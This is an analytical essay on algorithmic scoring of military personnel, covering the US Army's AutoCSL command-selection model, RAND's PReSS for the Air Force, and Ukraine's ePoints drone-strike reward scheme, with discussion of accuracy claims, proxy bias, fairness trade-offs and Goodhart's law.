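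AutoCSL uses three parts of each evaluation:

- **Senior rater's narrative:** up to several hundred characters of free text by an officer above the direct supervisor.
- **Senior rater's box:** a rating of potential. A senior rater can put at most 49% of officers in the top box.
- **Rater's box:** the direct supervisor's rating of performance, which has a similar limit.

Malejko's team trained the model on about 300,000 past evaluations. In July 2023 they ran it, sent the ranking to the Army's branches (such as infantry or military intelligence) and had an agreed list with the commanding general in about 18 hours. The process had taken up to eight weeks in earlier years. According to an Army statement on DVIDS, the military's media service, the algorithm replaced eight boards and produced roughly the usual number of invitations.

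Officials describe AutoCSL as decision support. In another DVIDS article, an official from the assessment programme called its output a recommendation. Branches could nominate officers they thought the algorithm had overlooked, and Army leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions. But nobody could have reread all the rejected files on Friday morning, since 1,000 files at five minutes each would take 83 hours. The branches probably looked for names they expected to see, which favours officers the career managers already know over equally good ones they don't.

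### How a random forest scores an evaluation

AutoCSL is a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. It doesn't generate text, although DefenseScoop calls it generative AI. Before a random forest can use a narrative, software has to turn the text into numbers, typically by recording which words and short phrases it contains. Each tree then sorts evaluations with a series of yes-or-no questions. Training builds each tree from a different random sample of past evaluations and considers only a random subset of questions at each step, so the trees make different mistakes.

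Suppose boards score evaluations from 1 to 6. One tree checks whether the senior rater ticked the top box, then whether the narrative includes a recommendation for battalion command. If both answers are yes, the tree predicts 5.4, the average score that human reviewers gave past evaluations with the same two answers. A second tree checks other things and predicts 4.9, and a third predicts 5.3. The forest averages the three predictions and gives the evaluation 5.2. A real forest uses many more trees.

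Malejko's team considered more complex models but found that the forest was about as accurate. Colonel Kristin Saling, who ran the command's Innovation Cell, said the team could also explain it. The developers could see which features drove a score, which helped persuade senior leaders, and could trace odd results to bad data. But several hundred trees are harder to read than the short rules in Huijzer and colleagues' dropout model. An analyst can delete a phrase from an evaluation, score it again and see how far the score falls, but an officer who gets no invitation would need someone to do that for them.

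### What 96.4% agreement means

The team's main result is that 96.4% of the model's scores came within half a point of a human's. The published accounts do not state whether this figure comes from evaluations held back from training. Holding evaluations back matters a great deal for random forests, as Bird and colleagues' study of Marine candidates showed.

The figure also depends on how widely human scores vary. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, a program that gave every evaluation the average score would be within half a point 68% of the time. If the standard deviation were a quarter of a point, it would be within half a point 95% of the time. AutoCSL is surely better than such a program, but the percentage alone doesn't show by how much.

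If the errors are independent, about one in six officers with five evaluations on file would have at least one score that is off by more than half a point. That does limited harm, because the score is averaged with the other four. Small errors in the same direction are worse. If the model scored all five evaluations 0.4 points too low, the team would count five successes, because each error is within half a point. But the officer's average would be 0.4 points lower than a board would have made it, which is enough for an officer near the cut-off to lose the invitation.

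When the model and a human reviewer disagree, the model isn't always wrong. Saling's team examined the cases where they differed most and found some in which the reviewer had missed something or scored too harshly. In others, a supervisor's bad writing had put a good officer at a disadvantage. A consistent scorer has advantages in such cases, but the people who judged the model fairer had also built it.

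### The missing intelligence officers

In October 2025 Major General Hope Rampy, the head of Human Resources Command, said that one year the algorithm had left out military intelligence officers because of the wording in their evaluations. Humans had to add more than 30 officers, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*.

Rampy did not give the wording, but the three invented trees above show how this can happen. Suppose an intelligence officer has top boxes and the senior rater recommends the officer to run a division's intelligence section, which in this example is the highest praise in that branch. The recommendation doesn't mention battalion command, so the first tree predicts 4.3 instead of 5.4. If the third also drops to 4.3 and the second stays at 4.9, the average is 4.5. With a cut-off of 4.8, the officer is excluded, although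 a board member from the same branch would have recognised the praise.

A model's overall accuracy can hide its failure in a single branch. If a branch received 3% of all evaluations, the model could misjudge every one of them and still be right 96.4% of the time. The Army would have to check accuracy separately for each branch to notice the failure.

Rampy said the algorithm improved because the Army could retrain it, and MeriTalk reports that the number of wrongly excluded officers fell to fewer than five a year. The published figures are hard to put in chronological order because Rampy spoke of four years of use without dating the failure, while the Army presented the 2023 list, with its dozen or so substitutions, as the first. The figures include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so they would also fall if branches trusted the list more and checked it less.

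A better test would give a random sample of rejected files to a board that doesn't know the algorithm's scores. The sample would have to be fairly large. If the algorithm rejected 1,000 officers and the board found no mistakes in 100 of their files, up to about 30 of the rejections (3%) could still be wrong. If the board found none in 300 files, up to about 10 could still be wrong.

### Why leaving out race, gender and branch is not enough

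Malejko's team did not train the model on race, gender or branch, but the model's failure with intelligence officers shows that this offers limited protection. The model could still put a branch at a disadvantage because the wording served as a proxy for branch. Shi, Caddell and Lensing (2019) had already used text mining to look for differences in how Army branches describe good performance. Leaving branch out may even have made the problem worse, since a model trained with it could have compared intelligence officers with each other.

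Gender and race can affect the scores in the same way. Saling told DefenseScoop that women and minority officers tended to have weaker files than white men, many of whom served in armour and infantry and held prestigious commands. The command did not yet know how much of the gap came from branch and opportunity. Branch alone could create a gap. In a hypothetical case where 60% of men and 30% of women served in combat branches, and the model selected 40% of officers from those branches and 20% from the others for invitation, 32% of the men and 26% of the women would be invited, even though the model had no information about gender.

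The team kept race, gender and branch in a separate file so that it could check the results for bias. This is more useful than deleting them, because measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to which. The published accounts do not include the findings of that check.

### Past boards as the training target

AutoCSL learned to reproduce the scores that earlier reviewers gave to evaluations. Its training data did not include which officers went on to command well, so it did not learn to identify them. If the reviewers overvalued a certain kind of career, a model that reproduced their scores perfectly would overvalue it too. Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*, warn that models trained on past decisions may perpetuate the errors and prejudices behind them.

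Personnel files may not identify the best commanders. Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* mentions an officer who ranked last of 30 on the board's list and first at the Command Assessment Program. This is only one case, and the assessment could have been wrong rather than the board's ranking. A former officer told the outlet that the comments in an evaluation averaged 18 words. Boards generally looked at five evaluations, so they had about 90 words of comments on each officer.

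The limits on top ratings add another distortion. Captain Nathaniel Fairbank, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes an Army centre where graduates of a selective artificial intelligence programme compete with each other for top ratings. At most half can get one, however good the group is. Only four of seven graduates recently won on-time promotion to major, compared with more than 80% of captains in general. Fairbank denies that this is an anomaly, but at an 80% promotion rate, chance alone would produce four or fewer promotions out of seven about 15% of the time. His argument about the ratings does not depend on those promotion figures. A board member who knows the centre can allow for its strong competition, while AutoCSL's three inputs contain information about that competition only where the senior rater mentions it.

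People who use the evaluations disagree about how informative they are. GAO, Congress's auditor, interviewed 19 promotion board members for *Military Officer Performance* (2024), and they said the evaluations gave them enough information. Some of the 31 other officers interviewed said overused or misused phrases obscured how people performed. GAO recommended that all four services it reviewed make a plan to assess their evaluation systems.

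To find out whether AutoCSL picks good commanders, the Army would need to measure how officers later performed in command, for example through surveys of the battalion's soldiers or records of commanders removed for misconduct. It would also have to invite a few randomly chosen officers from below the cut-off, for comparison. The Command Assessment Program could have provided a quicker comparison, because it tested officers on much more than their files. The Army cancelled the programme in 2025, went back to choosing commanders from files and said that earlier assessment results would not count.

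### RAND's scoring system for the Air Force

RAND, a research organisation that works for the Air Force, has developed a similar tool for more modest uses. *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (Schulker, Lim and colleagues, 2021) showed that standard machine learning could pick out strong records from the text of officers' evaluations. Schulker said in Federal News Network's *Air Force finds algorithm can help predict an officer’s future performance* that the aim was to score a record as a human judge would. Air Force evaluations suit this because their writers follow strict conventions and reserve certain phrases for the best officers. A recommendation for the Joint Staff, which serves the nation's top military officer, is a strong signal, and the word "joint" appeared throughout the model's list of important terms.

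The tool became the Personnel Records Scoring System, or PReSS. Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, used it to predict promotions to lieutenant colonel and colonel, along with the scores of boards that choose officers for further education. The simplest version breaks the text into terms, records which terms each file contains and fits a linear model to past decisions:

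Score = starting value + the weights of all the terms in the file

Suppose the starting value is 3.0, "Joint Staff" adds 0.6, a first-place ranking adds 0.8 and a lukewarm phrase subtracts 0.5. A file containing all three would score 3.9, and a reader can see why. RAND proposes using the weights to summarize the statements that most helped or hurt an officer. A board member could read the summary beside the file and reject the score if it rested on a misleading phrase.

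The linear models predicted about as well as deep learning, the more complex method behind today's chatbots. This supports the Army's decision to use a simpler model, at least for text this formulaic. Newer language models might handle unfamiliar phrases better and could have interpreted the intelligence officers' evaluations correctly. They would still reproduce the boards' preferences if developers trained them to match the boards.

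In October 2025 RAND extended PReSS to senior enlisted personnel. *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared models that used only the text, only structured data from the Air Force's personnel database, or both. The combined model (Model 3) performed best. Some features were linked to promotion throughout a career, while others became more or less important with seniority. RAND describes the accuracy as high, and higher than the earlier version's on stricter measures, but its summary gives no error rate that a commander could compare with AutoCSL's.

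Hyde and colleagues recommend that the Air Force use PReSS for field grade officers (majors to colonels) and senior enlisted personnel, to identify promising candidates, help personnel staff get through long records and perhaps give service members automatic feedback. They also describe it as an objective benchmark for checking the decisions of raters and career development teams. "Objective" is too strong, because the benchmark comes from other people's past decisions. A team that disagrees with it may have made a mistake or spotted a good officer whom earlier boards would have missed.

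Schulker has suggested that the tool could prompt a second look at a record that a person had passed over. This is much safer than AutoCSL's screening, because if the tool misreads an intelligence officer's evaluation, a human has still read the file and may rate it highly. But it saves no labour, and saving labour was the Army's main reason for building AutoCSL. RAND's 2021 report found that concerns about fairness and explainability were greatest when a system was used for decisions that change careers. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises starting with low-stakes uses and favours tools that summarise records.

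### Is an algorithm easier to audit than a board?

Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023) make a broader argument for using algorithms in RAND's *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*. They acknowledge that models trained on past decisions can repeat old biases. But they would still rather people used algorithms than decided alone, partly because an organisation can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet a fairness goal.

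An Air Force mistake in 2026 illustrates the advantage, although it involved no artificial intelligence. *‘Hard for everyone’* (Jowers, 2026) reports that the Air Force had used an outdated answer key for a test that counted towards promotion in its security forces. A staff member noticed the mistake after the Air Force announced the results. The Air Force re-scored all 2,285 candidates and found that 135 of the 586 people it had selected, or 23%, should not have been. It withdrew their promotions and found 135 others who should have been selected.

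Because the scoring followed a fixed rule, the Air Force could correct the rule, run it again and identify everyone affected. An algorithm allows the same kind of correction. If a board had been too harsh on intelligence officers for a day, a second board could reread the files, but its members would differ from the first board's in many ways besides harshness. Fixed rules are also dangerous, since one wrong key changed the results of 270 people in this case. Gelder and colleagues warn that machine learning can do more damage because of the scale at which it operates.

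Human boards can also be audited, as Cabreros and colleagues concede. In 2020 the Pentagon removed photographs from the files that promotion boards see. RAND later found that the gap in promotion rates between white and minority officers in the Army had narrowed, mainly for promotion to major, according to Military Times (2023). The finding was preliminary, and other changes after 2020 may have affected promotions. With an algorithm, analysts could isolate the effect of a piece of information by scoring the same files with and without it.

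To constrain an algorithm, the military must also decide what it means by fairness. Cabreros and colleagues identify three principles in defence policy and link each to a mathematical test. In a hypothetical competition for invitations among 1,000 men and 200 women, boards would call 40% of the men and 20% of the women strong candidates. A model that does not use gender invites 75% of the strong candidates and 10% of the others.

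| Principle | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No discrimination | The model does not use gender | Met |
| Merit | It invites the same share of strong men and strong women | Met: 75% of each |
| Representation | It invites the same share of all men and all women | Not met: 36% of men, 23% of women |

To invite 36% of the women, the model would have to invite 72 instead of 46. That would require a lower cut-off for women, which means using gender. The model would also invite more of the ten strong women who had missed out, and so a larger share of strong women than of strong men. In general, the three principles cannot all hold at once. Gelder and colleagues add that such corrections may be lawful only in limited circumstances.

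The merit test has a deeper problem, because "strong" means strong in the opinion of past boards. If those boards underrated women, a model that also underrates them can still pass. An audit against past decisions can detect where a model departs from the boards, as AutoCSL did with the intelligence officers, but it can't detect a bias that the model shares with them.

RAND is right that an algorithm is easier to rerun and alter than a board. This is an advantage only if someone audits the algorithm, includes the rejected files and has the authority to change the result. A service that uses an algorithm to save time may not set aside time for an audit.

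### Enlisted boards and the 2026 pilots

The Army is now testing algorithms on a much larger group, staff sergeants and more senior noncommissioned officers. The U.S. Army's *NCO Evaluation Board Changes* explains that evaluation boards rank these soldiers within each specialty. Rampy said that boards must review thousands of records and score even soldiers who aren't competitive for promotion. In the pilot that the Army announced in October 2025, software screens those soldiers out early so the board can spend its time on the rest. The Army would need new authority from Congress to use such software for officers' promotion boards.

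The Army describes two uses of the software, and they carry different risks. The software checks whether a soldier has completed the required schooling and held the required jobs, and a soldier who wrongly fails this check can point to a missing certificate. It also scores evaluation reports, and those scores are much harder to dispute. The Army has set the software to ignore names and branches, but the wording of the reports could still act as a proxy for them, as it did with AutoCSL. MeriTalk reports that a team reviews each step of the software's recommendations. It would be more reassuring to know how many rejected files the team reads in full.

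The Air Force is at an earlier stage. Its senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, said in May 2026 that it was experimenting with screening and ranking for promotion boards. According to Military Times (2026), Wolfe said the service was "not letting AI pick" officers, only automating background work so that people could judge the records more easily. This work can still influence the choice, because a tired board member may spend less time on a record that software ranks 400th out of 500 than on one it ranks tenth. MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*, a commentary by a retired colonel, argues that officers who miss promotion could challenge the result if the Air Force had not disclosed such sorting.

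The Navy is piloting an app that uses algorithms to suggest jobs to sailors. It combines their career records with their likely preferences and emails each sailor a list of ten possible posts. A couple of thousand sailors had taken part by April 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management* (2026). A bad suggestion does little harm because the sailor can ignore it and ask for something else.

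Ben Kohlmann, the Navy's assistant secretary for manpower, said that 40% more sailors had decided to stay for a second term than before. If 50 in 100 used to stay, 70 now would. That would be a large effect for an email, but Kohlmann did not describe a comparison group. Bonuses, the civilian job market or how the Navy chose sailors for the pilot could explain part of the rise. The Navy could test the email's effect by sending it to a random half of the sailors due to move. Kohlmann said the goal was to expand the pilot after validating that it works.

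### When a chatbot drafts the evaluation

AutoCSL and PReSS both rely on supervisors choosing their words carefully, but supervisors now have tools that can do this for them. Fairbank notes that CamoGPT, a secure text generator built by Army officers, was already widely used across the services before the Pentagon launched its own platform, GenAI.mil. In August 2026, Salesforce said that Human Resources Command had approved its AI agents for work with sensitive information (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*). It is unclear how many supervisors use such tools to write evaluations, but busy people who must write many similar paragraphs have an obvious reason to.

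Saling's team found good officers whose supervisors wrote badly, and a chatbot would help those officers by largely fixing the writing. But strong phrases are informative only while supervisors use them sparingly. For example, if 30% of officers are outstanding, and a phrase appears in 60% of their evaluations but only 10% of everyone else's, an officer whose evaluation contains it has a 72% chance of being outstanding. If chatbots put the phrase into 90% of outstanding officers' evaluations and 70% of the others', that chance falls to about 36%, only slightly above the 30% base rate.

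Inflated language is an old problem, but chatbots make it effortless to produce. Supervisors could also ask a chatbot to write whatever the algorithm scores highly. MyBaseGuide already advises airmen to use standard terms that an automated system can easily process. If PReSS showed people which statements raised their scores, as Hyde and colleagues suggest, supervisors could use that feedback in the next draft. Until every supervisor did this, officers would gain or lose depending on their supervisors' skill with the software.

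Chatbots would weaken the boxes less than the narratives, because the limit on a senior rater's top ratings would still apply. As narratives became more alike, a retrained AutoCSL would probably rely more on the boxes, which would hurt strong officers in strong groups like Fairbank's. A senior rater can use the narrative to explain that the second-best officer in an exceptional group would have come first elsewhere, but a chatbot can write the same explanation whether or not it is true.

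Retraining on newer evaluations would help with new vocabulary, and Malejko planned to do it every year. But a model needs human scores to learn how to score the new wording, and AutoCSL replaced the boards that supplied them. If the Army trained the model on the model's own earlier scores, it would repeat its mistakes more and more consistently. The Army would still need officers to score a random sample of evaluations by hand each year, preferably after asking the senior raters which evaluations they had written themselves.

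## Combat data and the ranking of units in Ukraine

Drones film what they attack, so Ukraine can judge its drone units on firmer evidence than an officer's written evaluation, which gives one superior's opinion. Since 2024 the Ukrainian government has awarded units points for confirmed strikes, ranked them by total and let them spend the points on equipment. The scheme, called ePoints, is the largest known use of mission data to judge and supply military units.

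Mykhailo Fedorov created the points scheme as minister of digital transformation. He became defence minister in January 2026 and set out to use data to judge brigades and their commanders as well. The army's leadership resisted, and President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in July, but the scheme is still running.

### From a strike to a purchase

A unit earns and spends points in six steps:

1. A drone crew attacks a target while the drone's camera records.
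2. The crew gathers proof of the result. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. In one strike in April 2026, the attack drone's video cut out as it reached a Russian soldier, and a surveillance drone then filmed the body.
3. The unit uploads the videos.
4. Analysts in Kyiv check the footage and record the target as hit or destroyed. They go through thousands of hits a day, according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.
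5. The unit receives points for that type of target. Brave1, the government agency behind the scheme, can then rank units by their total for the month.
6. The unit chooses equipment on Brave1 Market, an online shop, and orders it directly from the manufacturer. The state pays and arranges delivery.

People score videos using a list of point values, so a unit's total describes things that happened, whereas a readiness score from a wearable is a prediction. The point values are the most debatable part of this scoring, because officials have to decide how many soldiers a tank is worth.

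They keep the full list secret but have disclosed some of the values:

| Period | Soldier killed or badly wounded | Tank damaged | Tank destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2025 | 2 | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Mid-2025 | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| From autumn 2025 | 12 | 20 | 40 |

In mid-2025, destroying a tank earned nearly seven times as many points as killing a soldier, and a few months later only a little more than three times as many. The exact dates of the changes are uncertain. BBC reported that the points for killing a soldier had risen from 2 to 6 but didn't say when, and one of the analysts it interviewed spoke of a single point for a kill, perhaps as an illustration. The Washington Post places the next doubling in the autumn. UNN's *From December 1, the "ePoints" system for the military will start operating* presents the December change as the start of the whole scheme, which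 had already been running for about a year. That change was meant to encourage units to use ground robots.

Other point values also reflect officials' priorities. A captured soldier earns a unit ten times as many points as a dead one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. A drone pilot earns twice as many as an infantryman. Units also earn points for reconnaissance, for carrying supplies and for evacuating the wounded with unmanned vehicles.

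### How much the points buy

Fedorov said in 2025 that 90 to 95% of fighting units were taking part in the scheme. By June 2026, more than 400 combat units had joined an updated version, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In less than a year, they had ordered equipment worth 33 billion hryvnias (roughly $730 million), including over 500,000 drones. Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most...?* (2026) puts total orders by November above $2 billion and the delivery time for items in stock at about eight days. The $2 billion total may include purchases with ordinary money, which the market also accepts.

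Brave1's director gave no examples of what equipment costs in points, according to Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*. In November 2026, however, the National Guard's commander wrote that its units had accumulated 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). A point is therefore worth about $115. At that rate, killing an infantryman earns a unit about $1,400 of equipment, and destroying a tank earns about $4,600.

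Rewards are concentrated among the top units. Petrov reports that Brave1 awarded 914,101 points in May, apparently May 2026. A special operations centre of the Security Service of Ukraine earned 101,074 of them and the 414th Brigade, known as Madyar's Birds, earned 66,718, which together made up 18% of the total. If 400 units had shared the points equally, each would have had about 2,300. This gap shows which units get the most equipment, but not how much better they performed, because units vary greatly in size.

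### What Mission Control adds

A points total records a unit's successes but not how many flights they took. For that, commanders need a record of the failures too.

DELTA is the Ukrainian military's digital system for sharing battlefield data. Rustem Umerov, an earlier defence minister, announced a pilot in which units would file daily strike reports through a phone app linked to DELTA. dev.ua's *Digital rating of commanders' combat effectiveness* lists constant evaluation of commanders and units among the pilot's aims. Mission Control, a part of DELTA that Fedorov ordered into use at the end of January 2026, records every drone mission, including reconnaissance, minelaying, supply and evacuation as well as strikes.

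*Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that Mission Control replaced two written reports, which could take a busy unit several hours of spreadsheet work. Once a unit enters its data, a dashboard is ready within minutes. Units had filed over 150,000 mission reports by early March.

Suppose two units each destroy 100 targets of the same kind, but one needs 250 flights and the other needs 1,000. They earn the same number of points, but Mission Control shows the difference in flights. The second unit's commander can then look for the cause, which might be jamming, poor training or a bad batch of drones. The ministry can compare drone models in the same way. According to *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor, 2026), it now chooses which drones to buy based on how each model performs in combat. However, hit rate is an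 imperfect measure because a unit can raise it by turning down difficult missions.

Mission Control also lets battalions, the General Staff and the ministry see the same data at the same time, so a civilian minister can examine a battalion's work directly and no longer has to wait for generals to report on it. *Ukraine's new defence minister vows data-driven overhaul of military* (Hunder, 2026) reports that Fedorov planned a similar system for artillery crews and said people without measurable results could not stay.

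### Did higher rewards increase Russian losses?

Fedorov told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." Ukrainian officials say drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian soldiers in April 2026, and The Washington Post attributes part of that toll to the doubling of points for infantry in the autumn.

It is plausible that the change affected which targets crews chose. A crew with one drone left and a choice between a truck and three soldiers will take the price list into account. It is much harder to tell how many more soldiers died because of it. Even if confirmed kills had doubled within a month of the change, there would be several other possible explanations:

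- **Russian tactics:** Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward. Officials raised the reward because of this shift, which would have led to more infantry kills even at the old price.
- **Season:** Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less foliage to hide under.
- **Supply:** Units were getting more drones. Fedorov said that in five months of 2026 the ministry bought more than in all of 2025.
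- **Reporting:** A higher reward gives units a stronger reason to film and upload kills that they would previously have left unclaimed.
- **Counting:** Ukrainian figures combine the dead and the wounded, and an analyst told The Washington Post that some of the wounded may return to the fight.

Better reporting alone could greatly increase a unit's confirmed kills. Suppose a unit kills 100 Russian soldiers a month and has acceptable footage of 50. If the reward doubles and the unit starts sending a second drone to film the results, it might prove 80. Its confirmed kills would rise by 60% with no increase in actual kills. The second drone would also be unavailable for other work.

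The ministry could measure the effect by raising the reward in a random half of sectors first and in the rest two months later. Season and drone production would affect both halves alike. Mission Control would show whether crews in the first half flew more missions against infantry or only submitted proof of more of their kills. A wartime ministry may not want to delay a change it believes in, but two months is short, and officials already adjust the rewards regularly.

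### What units do for points

Soldiers from more than a dozen units gave the BBC mixed accounts. Volodymyr, of the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, said the scheme helped replace the drones that units use up quickly. A soldier of the 22nd Mechanised Brigade said it motivated worn-out men when little else could, but another soldier, with the callsign Snake, said points would not stop people from deserting.

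The most detailed complaint came from a soldier called Dymytro, who said that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and that some deliberately attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. A second strike can make military sense, since the Russians may recover and repair a damaged tank. But hitting a burned-out tank again has no military benefit and only produces a video.

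This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Confirmed hits were a good sign of a unit's usefulness when units were not rewarded for them. Now a unit can also raise its total by winning an argument over credit, picking easy targets or keeping useful information from its neighbours. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's new, young defence minister has won over many sceptics* reports that top-ranked units often do not share their live video or tactics with neighbouring units. A neighbour that uses a shared feed to reach the target first gets the points.

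Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), by two US Army lawyers, argues that the filming requirement is useful beyond scoring because it leaves evidence of whether crews attacked lawful targets. The article acknowledges that units might not submit footage of questionable strikes, or might attack on incomplete intelligence to earn points. It predicts that the shortage of drones will discourage careless strikes. However, the shortage also makes points more valuable, so it could either discourage or encourage such strikes.

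Officials have responded to such problems by awarding points for more activities, including evacuation and supply runs. This gives crews a reason to do work that a ranking based only on strikes would ignore. But a crew that spends the night watching a road on which nothing moves may be doing what its brigade needs while earning very few points. Fedorov answered that military strategy always remains the foundation. A commander can order the crew to watch the road, but the crew still gives up equipment it could have earned by doing other work.

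### Two units in different sectors

Ukrainska Pravda found that many top-ranked units do not have to hold a particular stretch of the front. They can go where the valuable targets are, and they often get priority for new staff. Mechanised brigades that do have to hold ground struggle to get even a couple of infantry recruits.

Suppose Unit A can choose its sector and picks one under heavy attack. Unit B supports a brigade in a quieter, wooded sector. B's crews are more skilled. Every hit by either unit kills a soldier or destroys a tank.

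| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers found | 500 | 150 |
| Tanks found | 20 | 4 |
| Share of targets hit | 40% | 50% |
| Points for soldiers | 2,400 | 900 |
| Points for tanks | 320 | 80 |
| Total points | 2,720 | 980 |

B, the better unit, gets 36% as many points as A. At $115 a point, A can order about $313,000 of equipment and B about $113,000. If A uses its new drones to find and hit more targets, the gap will widen next month, and a commander who looks only at the ranking will conclude that A is extending its lead on merit.

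A fairer comparison would measure each unit against the points an average unit would have earned from the same targets. If the average hit rate is 45%, an average unit would have earned 3,060 points in A's sector and 882 in B's. A is then 11% below average and B is 11% above. This correction is also flawed, because finding targets is a skill. A unit with poor reconnaissance would find fewer targets, so its expected score would be lower and it would look better than it should.

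Even a fair ranking would not determine which unit should get the next hundred drones. Unit A may already have enough drones for every target it finds, while Unit B may have too few. The ranking measures what each unit achieved with what it had, which can be very different from what it would achieve with more. Petrov reports that Brave1's director said the ministry could also single out weak units for improvement. Centrally supplied drones could also narrow the gap between units. Fedorov said that the ministry and the military took four months to agree on a baseline supply for every brigade.

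Some failures do not appear in a points table. A brigade's drone crews could score well while its infantry went hungry, and nobody earns points for reporting a lost position. In April 2026 the General Staff dismissed the commanders of the 14th Mechanised Brigade and the 10th Corps after photographs of emaciated Ukrainian soldiers appeared. Kyiv Independent's *14th Brigade, 10th Corps commanders dismissed* reports that the commanders faced allegations of losing positions, failing to support frontline troops and concealing the true situation.

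### The brigade audit

Soon after Fedorov took office, he ordered an audit of unit performance. RUSI's *The Dismissal of Ukraine's Defence Minister*, by the military analyst Jack Watling, reports that Fedorov concluded that about 20 of Ukraine's 120 brigades suffered disproportionately from poor leadership and kept underperforming because of it. He proposed to consolidate these brigades and move their people to better-led units that were short of soldiers. On this view, sending recruits to a badly led brigade meant losing them for little gain. Hunder lists RUSI among the institutes advising Fedorov's team, so its account may be closer to the ministry's view than to the General Staff's.

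The published accounts do not explain how the auditors measured performance or separated bad leadership from bad circumstances. If "sustained" meant several months, chance is an unlikely explanation. If monthly results were random, fewer than one of the 120 brigades would be expected to land in the bottom sixth three months in a row. But a brigade with a good commander could rank that low for three months because it stayed in a difficult sector and remained short of infantry.

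Fedorov's own complaints about the army suggest other causes of poor performance. *Lies, isolation, blocking* (Balachuk, 2026) lists 11 problems that Fedorov described at a briefing on 16 July, including the constant replacement of commanders, battalions moved from one brigade to another, and drones that went to loyal units first. Any of these could make a well-led brigade perform badly. According to the Kyiv Independent, Serhii Sternenko, an adviser to Fedorov, alleged that the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, had deliberately deprived some brigades of people and equipment because he disapproved of their commanders. If that is true, an audit of results could have blamed those commanders for shortages that Syrskyi had caused.

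Even a good audit would misjudge some brigades. Suppose 20 of the 120 are badly led, and the audit identifies 80% of them and clears 90% of the others. It would list 26 brigades as badly led, including ten with adequate leaders. Breaking up those ten would destroy working headquarters and separate soldiers who know each other. Any unit that replaced them in a difficult sector would probably start to underperform there too.

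The ministry could have checked its conclusion before consolidating anything. If leadership is the cause, a brigade's results should improve after it gets a new commander while its sector and supplies stay the same. If the sector is the cause, the brigade should improve when it moves, and its replacement should do worse after taking over the sector. Ukraine replaces commanders and moves brigades often enough for analysts to look for both patterns in past data, although it rarely does so at random.

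### Fedorov against Syrskyi

Fedorov argued at the July briefing that, without data, decisions about which units to support or reinforce rested on loyalty and favouritism. He wanted to find the commanders who were using technology to lose fewer soldiers in combat, and to give them people and equipment.

According to RUSI, the General Staff did the opposite of what the ministry wanted. The ministry ordered brigades to be consolidated, but Syrskyi set up three new ones. The ministry wanted to equip inventive units, but the army sent recruits first to the 425th Assault Regiment, known as Skelia, which relied on infantry attacks with heavy casualties and was accused of abusing its own soldiers. Commanders whom Fedorov had wanted to strengthen lost supporting equipment, so being rated a good commander on the ministry's data had apparently become a disadvantage.

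Syrskyi thought a procurement ministry was trying to seize direct command of units in the field. In a column that Bodnar summarises in *Syrsky replied to Fedorov*, he wrote that the minister is responsible for supply, policy and civilian control, while operations belong to the commander-in-chief. He denied promoting officers for personal loyalty and cited several well-known commanders as evidence, including Robert Brovdi, the drone commander he had recommended to lead the Unmanned Systems Forces. He also warned that an army of a million could not switch to fighting with drones in a few months without losing territory and lives, because drones need support from artillery, air defence and engineers.

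The most direct objection to the scoring systems is that their data are incomplete. Nieczypor reports that Fedorov wanted to assess the results of operations exclusively from digital systems such as DELTA. Critics accused him of leaving the judgement of combat effectiveness to algorithms that ignored battlefield realities. "Algorithms" may be misleading, since the accounts describe counts, rankings and dashboards rather than a model that picked out bad commanders. But the criticism also applies to a simple count, as the example of Units A and B shows. If Fedorov did mean "exclusively", he was relying too heavily on the data.

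The General Staff's methods were no easier to defend. Syrskyi acknowledged that assault units received a disproportionate share of recruits and justified this by their heavier losses, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's General Staff announces audit of unit staffing, manpower allocation*. That rule is also based on a number, and it sends the most recruits to the units that lose the most people. Syrskyi wrote that a strategy should be judged by the situation on the battlefield. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help outsiders distinguish a general's judgement from his preferences. With a ranking, critics can at least argue about the sector, the prices and the missing data.

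A workable compromise would have been to use the data to choose which brigades to inspect, and to let the officers who visited them judge their performance. An inspector can find out in a day that a third of a brigade's battalions have been transferred to other formations. This compromise would have required some trust between the ministry and the General Staff, and there was very little by the summer.

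### Why Zelensky dismissed Fedorov

On 15 July Zelensky announced that Fedorov would not be part of the new government, giving Fedorov's conflict with Syrskyi as the reason. *Syrsky Breaks Silence After Fedorov's Attack* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Zelensky said the disagreements between the ministry and the military leadership had become unsustainable. Another official complaint was slow progress in reforming conscription. Fedorov blamed the General Staff because it oversees the recruitment centres, while Syrskyi said that preparing the legislation was the ministry's job.

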